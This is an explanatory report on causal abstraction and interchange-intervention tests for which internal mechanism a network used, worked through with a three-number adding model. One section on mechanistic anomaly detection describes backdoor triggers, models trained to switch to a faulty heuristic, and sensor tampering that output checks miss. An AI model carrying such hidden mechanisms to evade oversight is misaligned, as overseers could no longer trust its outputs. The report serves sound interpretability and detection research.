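# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of which mechanism produced a model's output

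## What is a mechanism label, and why can it not be read off the output?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a short step-by-step description, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", is a correct account of what happens inside a neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of networks as well as their answers. Researchers test a description by changing the network's internal state partway through a computation and checking whether the output changes as expected from the description. Most of this work concerns a network as a whole, but the same experiments can also provide evidence about mechanism labels. A mechanism label is a claim about which of several procedures the network followed on one particular input.

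Labels are needed because different procedures can produce the same answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways. One may rely on features that hold up in new situations, and the other on a shortcut that does not. Both get the same score on any test of outputs that doesn't include a case where the shortcut fails.

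### What there is to look at inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input enters as lists of numbers, and each stage of the chain, called a layer, turns the lists it receives into new ones. The intermediate numbers computed for a given input are the network's activations. Training fixes the weights, so only the activations change from one input to the next. Anyone with full access to the network can record every activation and can also overwrite activations in the middle of a run. For this reason, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks closed and controlled systems, which don't have the usual causal inference problem of unobserved variables. The difficulty is in working out what the activations mean.

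Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and keeps one list of numbers for each token. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the list. Each computes an update from it and adds the update to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the residual stream after layer L as

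h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)],

where h(0) is the numerical form in which the text enters. Everything that later layers have to work with sits in this sum, so it is a natural place to look for an intermediate result.

That result is often not stored in any single number. Individual coordinates tend to respond to several unrelated things, and no operation in the residual stream treats one coordinate differently from another. A quantity may therefore lie along any direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the coordinates. A few directions together span a linear subspace, just as two directions span a plane in three-dimensional space. Researchers who look for a variable in a network usually look for a subspace that carries it and ignore the activations outside that subspace.

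### Three ways to add three numbers

The running example is a network that receives three numbers X, Y and Z and returns their sum. Geiger and colleagues used an imagined network of this kind to explain their method. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) built a real one in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, until it solved the task perfectly for numbers from 1 to 10. The prompt takes up six tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, so the residual stream after any layer consists of 4,608 numbers. The training did not specify how the network should compute the sum.

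A person could do the sum in several ways, and each can be written as a candidate algorithm, a small causal model with named intermediate variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines such a model as a graph without loops, in which input nodes feed inner nodes, which feed output nodes. Pîslar and colleagues give each candidate one inner variable P and one output O. Here are three of them, worked through for the input 2, 3, 4.

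| Candidate algorithm | Inner variable | Output | Value of P | Value of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y first | P = X + Y | O = P + Z | 5 | 9 |
| Y and Z first | P = Y + Z | O = X + P | 7 | 9 |
| All at once | P = X + Y + Z | O = P | 9 | 9 |

The entries in the last column must agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* requires any algorithm for a task to output the correct answer in normal operation. A network that solves the task perfectly also does this, so the network and all three candidates return the same number on each of the 1,000 possible inputs. Running more inputs therefore can't show which candidate the network uses. A perfect network also has no errors that could hint at its mechanism. If a network's errors clustered where X + Y is greater than ten, for instance, one would start to suspect that it computes X + Y.

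The list of candidates is also incomplete. The model could add X and Z first, and Pîslar and colleagues note that any task has infinitely many algorithms, since one can always add useless steps. The candidates also differ in how specific they are. "All at once" specifies no partial sum, so less of it could be wrong.

The value of P (5, 7 or 9) separates the candidates, but this does not work on every input. When X equals Z, as it does for 100 of the 1,000 inputs, X + Y and Y + Z are the same number, and the two orders of addition differ only in which variables were added to get it.

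### A claim about the network and a claim about one input

A mechanism label states which candidate algorithm the network used to produce its output on a particular input. A claim about the network as a whole, such as "this network adds X and Y first", settles the label of every input only if it holds without exception.

Suppose a network adds X and Y first whenever X is larger than Z, and adds Y and Z first otherwise. Neither order correctly describes the network as a whole, but each input still has a definite label. The label is "X and Y first" for 7, 2, 1 and "Y and Z first" for 1, 2, 7. Pîslar and colleagues model their fine-tuned GPT-2 in a similar way, with different computational states for different inputs, because they found that a single candidate only partly described its middle layers.

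Research on circuits, the sub-networks that carry out some behaviour, has split along similar lines. Barez and colleagues distinguish work on capability circuits from work on query-level circuits. A capability circuit counts as a success if it recovers the model's performance over a whole dataset of queries, even if the model uses other parts to answer a few of them. A query-level circuit traces how the model reached its decision on a single query. This is closer to a mechanism label, but researchers still have to determine which candidate algorithm the traced parts carry out.

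Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" among interpretability researchers, two of which refer more to communities than to methods. In the narrowest technical use, a mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a causal model into others, and a mechanistic explanation must account for the output through the network's intermediate representations. This excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs, as well as mere correlations between activations and inputs. A mechanism label is mechanistic in this narrow sense because it specifies which variables the network computed on the way to its answer.

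A label also depends on the researcher's list of candidate mechanisms. If the list contains only the two orders of addition, an input on which the network did something else will get a wrong label or none.

### Who wants such labels

Much of the demand for mechanism labels comes from mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced by a different internal mechanism from the one behind its outputs on trusted data. The idea goes back to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research plan from 2022 ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge). Its example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to swap in a fake or tamper with the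 cameras, the model may predict the same picture. The aim is to find the normal reason for the prediction and check whether it still applies on each new input.

A mechanistic anomaly lies in how the model handles an input. The input itself may look ordinary, and a model can process a very odd input in the normal way. A detector does not have to explain the unusual mechanism. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe its job as noticing that such a mechanism is active and passing the case on for closer study. Their example is an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because it has detected the features of an airplane or because someone has put a small checkerboard pattern in the picture. The pattern triggers a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trained into the network. If the picture with the checkerboard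 also shows an airplane, the answer is correct, so checking its accuracy will not reveal the backdoor.

To test a detector, experimenters must know, by means other than the detector, which outputs came from the unusual mechanism. With backdoors, they know where the triggers are. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions one like Bob. Their tests include questions on which both methods give the same answer. No detector worked across all their models and tasks, and they concluded that evaluation needs to improve along with detection. In both designs, the experimenters know what they trained the model to do, but this does not establish that the model did exactly that on a given input.

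The distinctions that the Alignment Research Center ultimately cares about don't involve a planted trigger. For example, a model may write a story character's wrong answer to a factual question because it doesn't know the right one, or because it takes the character to be ignorant. Similarly, a model may agree that at least one of two propositions is true because it believes the first or because it believes the second. Without a trigger to check, the correct mechanism labels would have to come from inside the network, and a causal test of mechanisms could help find them.

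It may not always be possible to tell mechanisms apart, even in principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for primes. The test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. All primes pass for every a, and so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Primes and Carmichael numbers both pass because p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p of n, but this condition holds for different reasons. When n is prime, it holds trivially, because the only prime factor is n itself. For 561, it is a coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

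The post gives perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. It also acknowledges that primality is not a real counterexample, since better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and that it has no clear example of a case without an efficient method. The example also stretches the word "mechanism", because the Fermat test goes through the same steps on a prime as on 561. The difference is a fact about the number that none of those steps represents, so a label that names the steps would be the same for both. Mechanism labels can thus capture differences in what a network computes, but they may miss some of the differences in "reasons" that the Alignment Research Center has in mind.

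### Why it is not enough to read the activations

If the candidates differ in the value of P, a researcher can look for P in the network's activations. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the activations. The researcher could record the residual stream at some layer for many inputs and train a probe to predict X + Y. If the probe succeeded, that might suggest that the network adds X and Y first, but it would not prove it.

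A linear probe can predict X + Y from a layer's activations even if the layer has not added X and Y. Suppose the layer only holds X, Y and Z, each along its own direction, so that a·h = X, b·h = Y and c·h = Z, where h is the list of activations and the dot stands for a weighted sum. Then (a + b)·h = X + Y, so a linear probe will find the weights a + b and predict X + Y without error, although the only addition took place in the probe. A probe with weights b + c predicts Y + Z just as well from the same activations, so probe accuracy supports the rival candidate mechanisms equally.

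A probe can also detect a sum that the network computed but never used. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe detects information that, by design, has no causal role. They raise a related objection to attribution methods, which score each part of a network by its contribution to the output, because a researcher cannot determine from a single score what the part encodes or what the network combines it with.

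The worry about probes has proved justified in practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that early probing studies often lacked proper baselines, and that many methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Johnston and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in anomaly detectors that work on activations. In the original data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by picking up the name and ignoring how the model arrived at its answer. When they used 16 names of each kind, one detector they tested on both versions did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. This fits their suspicion that the detectors had relied partly on the names.

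A probe's finding can still be a useful starting point. As Barez and colleagues note, probing becomes mechanistic once researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model. For the input 2, 3, 4, a probe may find a 5 somewhere in the residual stream. An experimenter can change that 5 to a 9 and run the rest of the computation. If the network gets its answer by adding Z to this number, the output will change from 9 to 13. If no later step uses the number, the output will stay at 9. An interchange intervention makes this kind of change by copying the corresponding activations from the network's run on another input, such as 4, 5, 1, where X + Y is 9.

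## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

Changing a 5 to a 9 inside the network tests one prediction of "X and Y first". The algorithm correctly describes the network only if every such change has the same effect as the matching change to the algorithm. Making this exact requires a common format for networks and algorithms, rules for translating between them, and a definition of a change.

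### Networks and algorithms in one format

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. "X and Y first" has five variables. X, Y and Z range from 1 to 10, P from 2 to 20 and O from 3 to 30, and the mechanisms of the last two are

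P = X + Y and O = P + Z.

The inputs depend on nothing else, so their mechanisms are constants, and running the model on an input means overwriting those constants.

A network fits the same format. Each activation is a real-valued variable, and the weights determine its mechanism. Since neither model contains loops, working forward from the input gives the values of all the variables. Solve(M) stands for these values in a model M.

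A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants, and M with a subscript i is the model after intervention i. Fixing P at 9 on the input 2, 3, 4 raises the output to 13. X and Y stay at 2 and 3, although they no longer add up to P, because the intervention cuts P off from its causes and can change only what comes after P. In "Y and Z first", fixing P at 9 gives 2 + 9 = 11, and in "All at once" it gives 9. The candidates are therefore different causal models, even though their outputs agree when there is no intervention.

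### Two routes to the same result

Call the network L (for low-level) and the candidate algorithm H (for high-level). A state map τ (tau) takes a complete set of activations and returns a value for each variable of H. An intervention map ω (omega) takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

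On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting activations. On the right, one translates the intervention first, then applies it to the algorithm. Both must give the same values. If i is the change to the activations that represents setting P to 9, and the input is 2, 3, 4, the network's final state must translate to X = 2, Y = 3, Z = 4, P = 9 and O = 13.

The maps can be undefined for parts of the network's state space, since most combinations of activations never occur and don't represent any sum. But every state of the algorithm, and every intervention on it under consideration, must have a counterpart in the network. The map ω must also preserve order, so if one intervention fixes everything another fixes, and more, the same must be true of their translations.

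The strictness of the condition depends on which interventions ω covers. If ω covers only the choice of input, τ can compute P from the input itself, and all three candidates pass because the network returns correct sums. The condition tests mechanism only when ω also covers interventions on P, which require specifying where P is in the network.

### A group of neurons for each variable

Constructive abstraction also specifies where in the network each variable of the algorithm is located. It starts from an alignment, which divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. For each variable of the algorithm, a function π (pi) maps the state of its group to the variable's value. Together, these functions make up τ and determine ω. An intervention on the network translates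 into "P is 9" if it sets every variable in P's group, and no others, to values that π maps to 9. An intervention that sets only half the group has no translation. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two answers. In their hand-built network, two neurons deal with the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. If the objects match, both neurons are at zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The two neurons therefore form the group for "the first pair matches", and π maps their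 values to true if they are equal and false otherwise. Neither neuron is enough alone, because each is also at zero for one kind of mismatch.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment between a network and an algorithm breaks down into three operations. The first drops the neurons that the algorithm ignores. The second merges each remaining group of neurons into a single variable. The third merges values that make no difference, such as the many ways in which two objects can fail to match. They could check the condition exhaustively for their hand-built network, which compares pairs drawn from three shapes. There are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base input with one source input, and 531,441 combinations of a base input with two source inputs.

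### When one neuron carries parts of several variables

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. A toy model from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two neurons that hold them in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The neurons preserve both inputs perfectly, but each neuron depends on both. No grouping gives x₁ a neuron of its own.

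Rotating the coordinate system back by 20 degrees before forming the groups fixes this. One axis then carries x₁ and the other x₂. The rotation can be undone, so it loses no information, and the rotated model describes the same causal system. In this report's terms, the rotation is an alignment map.

Interventions become more complicated, though. Suppose x₂ is 1 and we want to change x₁ from 0 to 1. Both neurons have to change, from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). A hard intervention on the neurons would set both to constants, which would also fix x₂. To set x₁ and still let the network determine x₂, we need an operation that runs the old mechanism, rotates the result, replaces one coordinate and rotates back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call operations of this general type interventionals, because they turn old mechanisms into new ones instead of discarding the old ones.

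An interventional can be any change to the model. Interventionals count as interventions on separate variables only if they share two properties of hard interventions. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Interventions on rotated coordinates meet both requirements.

The change of basis also matters in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work on a network trained for the matching task found no groups of individual neurons that could serve as the algorithm's variables. Rotating a hidden layer's activations was enough to reveal the variables.

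### How the criterion took shape

The exact-transformation condition goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They used hard interventions and asked whether a suitable ω exists for a given τ. They also showed that exact transformations can be chained, so an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction. Their models were probabilistic, with background factors that vary at random, so an intervention led to a distribution over outcomes. They did not focus on neural networks.

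The condition turned out to be too easy to meet. Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), found two models that were "completely unrelated" and yet exact transformations of each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) attributes this to states with equal probabilities. If several states of the detailed model are equally likely, τ can shuffle them without changing any probability the condition depends on, even if the shuffle makes no causal sense.

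Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in stages. A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background factors, which rules out matches that depend on a particular choice of probabilities. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes a τ-abstraction as also needing a map between the background factors of the two models. A τ-abstraction is "strong" if it covers every intervention on the high-level model, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats as the ordinary case. Beckers and Halpern were also among the first to define constructive abstraction explicitly, and they showed by example that some exact transformations are not constructive. Economists and computer scientists had long used the underlying idea of grouping small variables into large ones.

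Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, adapted the theory to neural networks. They left out probability because a network with fixed weights computes the same activations each time it runs on a given input. Their main addition was the interventional, which lets the theory cover variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They also let π be undefined for activations that no input produces, whereas Beckers and Halpern had required a value for every state. Because an exact match either holds or fails, they defined graded versions as well. One of these is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

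### What the adding network would have to do

For "X and Y first" to be a constructive abstraction of the GPT-2 model that adds three numbers, some part S of its activations must play the role of P. S could be a subspace of the residual stream after some layer. Write S(x′, y′, z′) for the state of S when the network runs on the source input x′, y′, z′. If we run the network on a base input x, y, z and overwrite S with that state, the output must be

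x′ + y′ + z.

This has to hold for every base and every source, which makes a million combinations.

For the formula to hold, the source's third number must have no influence, so S must not pass on anything about Z that later layers use. The base's first two numbers must have no influence either. If the output relied partly on another part of the network that carried the 5 from the input 2, 3, 4, putting a 9 into S would not reliably produce 13. Finally, any two states of S that stand for the same sum must be interchangeable. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9 may produce different activations in S, but later layers must treat those activations the same way.

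Suppose the network has already added Y and Z at the chosen layer, so that it holds only X and Y + Z. On 2, 3, 4 it holds 2 and 7, and on 4, 5, 1 it holds 4 and 6. Copying the first number from the second run into the first gives 4 + 7 = 11. Copying the second gives 2 + 6 = 8, and copying both gives 10. "X and Y first" fails here because it predicts 13, which none of these copies produces. "Y and Z first" passes because it predicts 8, the result of copying the second number.

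At an earlier layer the outcome may differ. If the network still holds X, Y and Z along three separate directions, copying the first two gives 4 + 5 + 4 = 13, as "X and Y first" predicts. Copying the last two gives 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, as "Y and Z first" predicts. Both candidates can pass, although the network hasn't added anything yet. The definition permits this because π may merge values, and here π performs the addition by mapping a 4 and a 5 to "P is 9".

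Passing the test therefore shows that one separable part of the network carries the influence of X and Y, and that later layers respond only to their sum. This is a narrower claim than "the network computes X + Y at this point". A mechanism label based on this criterion has to specify a location, because otherwise both orders of addition may fit the same network.

### Causal scrubbing asks for no change

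Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests the same kind of hypothesis by replacing everything that should not matter and checking that the output stays the same, rather than by changing P and predicting a new output.

Under the hypothesis "X and Y first", only the sum of X and Y matters in S. For the base input 2, 3, 4, scrubbing may therefore replace the state of S with its state on 1, 4, 9, where the sum is also 5. The part that carries Z can take its state from 8, 8, 4, where Z is also 4. Everything the hypothesis leaves out takes its state from randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network still returns 9. Scrubbing uses the candidate algorithm only to choose the replacements and does not intervene on it, so it does not establish which change to the network corresponds to which change to the algorithm.

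A loophole in causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to a hypothesis in which each variable stores everything computed before it. Every detail then counts as important, so scrubbing isn't allowed to replace anything. Such a hypothesis fails the causal abstraction criterion, because storing values does not predict what the network will output after an intervention.

Causal scrubbing also usually compares average results before and after the replacements. If the replacements raise the output by one on half the inputs and lower it by one on the other half, the average stays the same. An interchange intervention gives a separate result for each pair of base and source inputs, which is more useful for labelling single inputs. But averaging is a convention, and one could score scrubbing input by input.

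Scrubbing is the stricter test in another respect. Suppose an intermediate result reaches the output by two routes, one direct and one through a further step. An interchange intervention on that result changes what both routes receive. Scrubbing treats each route as having its own copy of the result and can take the copies from different inputs, so it can expose a hypothesis that works only when both copies come from the same input. The computation scrubbing requires can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

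Both tests miss some errors because in practice they compare only outputs. For example, a candidate could contain an extra variable that records whether Z is even and affects nothing. The full criterion requires a group of neurons for this variable, since τ must return a value for every variable, but comparing outputs cannot show that the group is missing.

The strictest test is not always the best. In mechanistic anomaly detection, a test would defeat the purpose if it were so strict that the explanation of normal behaviour had to include the unusual mechanism already.

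### Does everything implement everything?

Philosophers asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation long before anyone asked it of language models. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation so that each step in one matches a step in the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Hilary Putnam and John Searle made this answer look trivial. A rock passes through a long series of physical states, and if any mapping is allowed, one can pair these states, in order, with the steps of a program. The rock would then count as implementing the program.

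David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have parts. Each part needs its own counterpart in the physical system, and the causal relations between the counterparts must match those in the computation. This rules out simply pairing the rock's states with the computation's states, because that pairing implies nothing about what would have happened if one part of a state had been different.

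Geiger, Harding and Icard propose using causal abstraction to make this reply precise. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a change of variables from some suitable class. The account applies to a causal model of the system. A neural network's code and weights already provide such a model, but for a brain or a rock, researchers must first choose one.

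Most of the difficulty lies in the word "suitable". They describe a circuit for the matching task that never works out whether the second pair matches. One unit, D₁, checks the first pair. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. We can define a new variable that is true when D₁ and D₂ agree. This variable is true exactly when the second pair matches, and together with D₁ it determines D₂. After this relabelling, the circuit is the step-by-step algorithm. Intervening on "the first pair matches" then requires fixing D₁'s value and rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the last two objects.

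If there are no limits on which changes are allowed, this circuit counts as checking the second pair, though many people would deny that it does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves more generally that, without such limits and under mild conditions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. This revives the old worry that implementation is trivial, in a form that Chalmers's causal requirements don't remove.

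Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result and still defend their definition. Even an odd change of variables gives a way to control the system, and if causal explanation is about control, they see no reason to require more of implementation as such. They think the odd cases lack explanatory value. We usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we expect the child to manage with shapes and arrows too. An algorithm found through an odd change of variables gives us no reason to expect this. Restricting the changes to rotations and other linear maps is one way to stay close to variables that the network itself uses, but they consider the right restriction an open question, and the answer may depend on the kind of system and task.

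This defence works better for "implements" than for a mechanism label. Someone who asks whether the network added X and Y first on the input 2, 3, 4 wants an answer that rules out the alternatives, and a definition that every candidate satisfies can't provide one. The restriction on the change of variables is therefore part of the label's meaning.

On the same account, a network that departs from an algorithm on even one input is, strictly speaking, implementing a different algorithm. Suppose the adding network follows "X and Y first" except on 7, 8, 9, where S takes the state that normally stands for 14. The algorithm it implements then has an exception for that input written into P's mechanism. This is awkward, because we would like to say that the network has misrepresented 7 + 8. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for instance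 because it predicts more. We can call the 14 an error only if we prefer that algorithm, even though it fits the network slightly less well.

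## How is an interchange intervention run and scored?

An interchange intervention, which some papers call activation patching, tests "X and Y first" on one combination of base and source. Testing every combination takes a million interventions. As before, S is the part of the network's activations that the alignment assigns to the variable P.

### One intervention, step by step

Take the base input 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 6, 9.

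1. Run the network on the source input and store the state of S. Nothing else from this run matters, including its answer, 19.
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the layer that contains S.
3. Overwrite S with the stored state, leave the other activations in that layer alone, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. On the source input P is 4 + 6 = 10, so fix P at 10 on the base input. The output is 10 + 3 = 13.
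5. Check whether the network's answer is also 13.

The weights stay the same, and the layers after S recompute their activations from the altered state. A language model returns a probability for every possible token, so its most probable answer counts as its output. The algorithm's prediction depends on which input is the base and which is the source. With 4, 6, 9 as the base and 1, 2, 3 as the source, it predicts 3 + 9 = 12.

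The experimenter copies a state because nobody knows in advance which activations stand for 10. If the hypothesis is right, any input whose first two numbers add up to 10 supplies a suitable state. In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use the same idea to define π, the function that translates states of S into values of P. π maps a state to 10 if the state occurs on an input where the algorithm sets P to 10. If the same state also occurred on an input with a different sum, π would have to give it two values, and the abstraction would fail under that alignment.

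### Choosing a separating pair

The network's answer after the intervention depends on which of the source's numbers S carries. If later layers get those numbers only from S, each number S carries changes the answer by its source value minus its base value. For the source 4, 6, 9, these differences are 3, 4 and 6. For the source 4, 5, 6, they are all 3.

| What S holds | Answer with source 4, 6, 9 | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 |
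|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| X only | 9 | 9 |
| Y only | 10 | 9 |
| Z only | 12 | 9 |
| X + Y | 13 | 12 |
| X + Z | 15 | 12 |
| Y + Z | 16 | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 | 15 |

With 4, 6, 9 as the source, all eight possibilities give different answers. With 4, 5, 6, every two-number hypothesis predicts 12, so an answer of 12 shows only that S carries two of the three numbers. Geiger and colleagues used this second pair in 2021 to introduce the method. It illustrates the arithmetic well, but an experiment with it could not distinguish their hypothesis from the other two orders of addition.

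The rule is to work out each candidate's prediction before running the network, and to use only separating pairs, meaning pairs for which the candidates being compared predict different outputs. In the adding task, a pair separates X + Y from Y + Z unless X and Z change by the same amount. A pair can also separate only some of the candidates. The earlier example, with base 2, 3, 4 and source 4, 5, 1, separates X + Y, which predicts 13, from Y + Z and X + Z, which both predict 8.

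Random pairs are often good enough in this task. Of the million combinations, 6.7 percent fail to distinguish X + Y from Y + Z, and about 19 percent leave at least two of the three two-number hypotheses tied. Tasks with two possible answers are harder because two wrong mechanisms will often agree by chance.

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper has a related but weaker requirement that a pair be "impactful", meaning that the intervention changes the algorithm's output. The pair with source 4, 5, 6 is impactful but doesn't separate the orders of addition. A pair can also separate two candidates when one of them predicts no change. For example, with base 1, 2, 3 and source 2, 1, 9, X + Y predicts 6, the normal answer, while Y + Z predicts 11.

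The same reasoning applies to a language example in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026). The base question is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts. Its options are labelled X, C, P and A, and "brown" comes second, so the answer is C. The source question's options are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the copied subspace carries the position of the correct option, the model should answer A, the fourth label in the base question. If it carries the letter itself, the model should answer D, and if it carries nothing relevant, the model should still answer C. If both questions used the same labels in the same order, position and letter would predict the same answer.

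Sometimes experimenters need to hold other quantities fixed as well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit addition, using pairs of problems in which the carry into one column differed but the preceding output digit and the carry out of the column stayed the same. Copying the carry should then change exactly one digit of the answer, while copying the preceding digit should change nothing, so the experimenters could not mistake that digit for the carry.

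### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single pair gives a match or a mismatch. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches over many pairs. For n possible inputs and one inner variable,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1{ N(b, S ← s) = A(b, P ← s) }.

Here b is the base and s is the source. N(b, S ← s) is the network's answer on b after S takes the state it has on s, and A(b, P ← s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching intervention on P. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm has several inner variables, each can take its value from a different source, and the average is then over combinations of one base with several sources.

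*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines the score over all pairs but notes that researchers often have to sample, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, there are a million ordered pairs. The 2025 theory paper therefore defines IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions. The same network, algorithm and alignment can get different scores under different distributions, so a reported IIA means little unless the experimenters describe how they chose the pairs.

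The score also depends on how easily a wrong hypothesis can match by chance. If S really holds Y + Z, "X and Y first" has an IIA of 6.7 percent, because both hypotheses predict the same output on 6.7 percent of pairs. A score near 100 percent would therefore be strong evidence against Y + Z. In a balanced yes-or-no task, a wrong hypothesis can reach about 50 percent.

IIA uses only the algorithm's output, as Muratore and Mathis also point out, so two algorithms that assign P the same values and respond identically to changes in P will always have the same IIA. A mechanism label that distinguishes between them requires further interventions on variables they don't share.

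### A network with perfect answers and imperfect IIA

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
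| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | false |

All four answers are correct. The candidate algorithm stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, then returns "true" if both are 1. The alignment assigns V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂.

With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, intervening on the first variable changes V₁ to 1 in the algorithm. V₂ is already 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.50. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

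With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 interventions. The algorithm returns "true" on eight of them, but the network does so on only two. The other six are failures, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 percent.

This score is inflated because eight of the 32 interventions pair an input with itself. Copying an input's own activations back into its run changes nothing, so a network that gives correct answers passes all eight. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA on such pairs is just ordinary accuracy. Without these pairs, the score falls to 18 out of 24, or 75 percent.

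Even 75 percent overstates the match. The network's two "true" answers both come from pairing 1, 1 with itself, so on the remaining 24 interventions it always answers "false", which happens to be correct 18 times. Of the eight interventions that should change the answer, the network gets only four right, because it never changes "false" to "true".

With n inputs, self-pairs make up 1/n of all pairs, or only 0.1 percent in the adding task, so they matter less as inputs are added. Pairs on which the algorithm predicts no change are a more persistent problem because their share may not shrink. A network that answers correctly will pass all of them if the intervention has no effect on its output. Reporting a separate score on impactful pairs leaves these out. Similarly, a separate score on separating pairs leaves out those that can't distinguish the algorithm from a specific rival.

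### Interchange interventions on rotated activations

So far S has been a set of neurons. If several variables share the same neurons, the experimenter copies chosen coordinates of the rotated activations instead, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call a distributed interchange intervention. Muratore and Mathis write the operation as

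h_new = Πh_s + (I − Π)h_b,

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, Π projects onto the chosen subspace, and I − Π keeps everything outside it.

The 2023 paper illustrates the difference with another network that returns "true" only if both inputs are 1. Much like the tilted network in the previous section, it holds its inputs at an angle of 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

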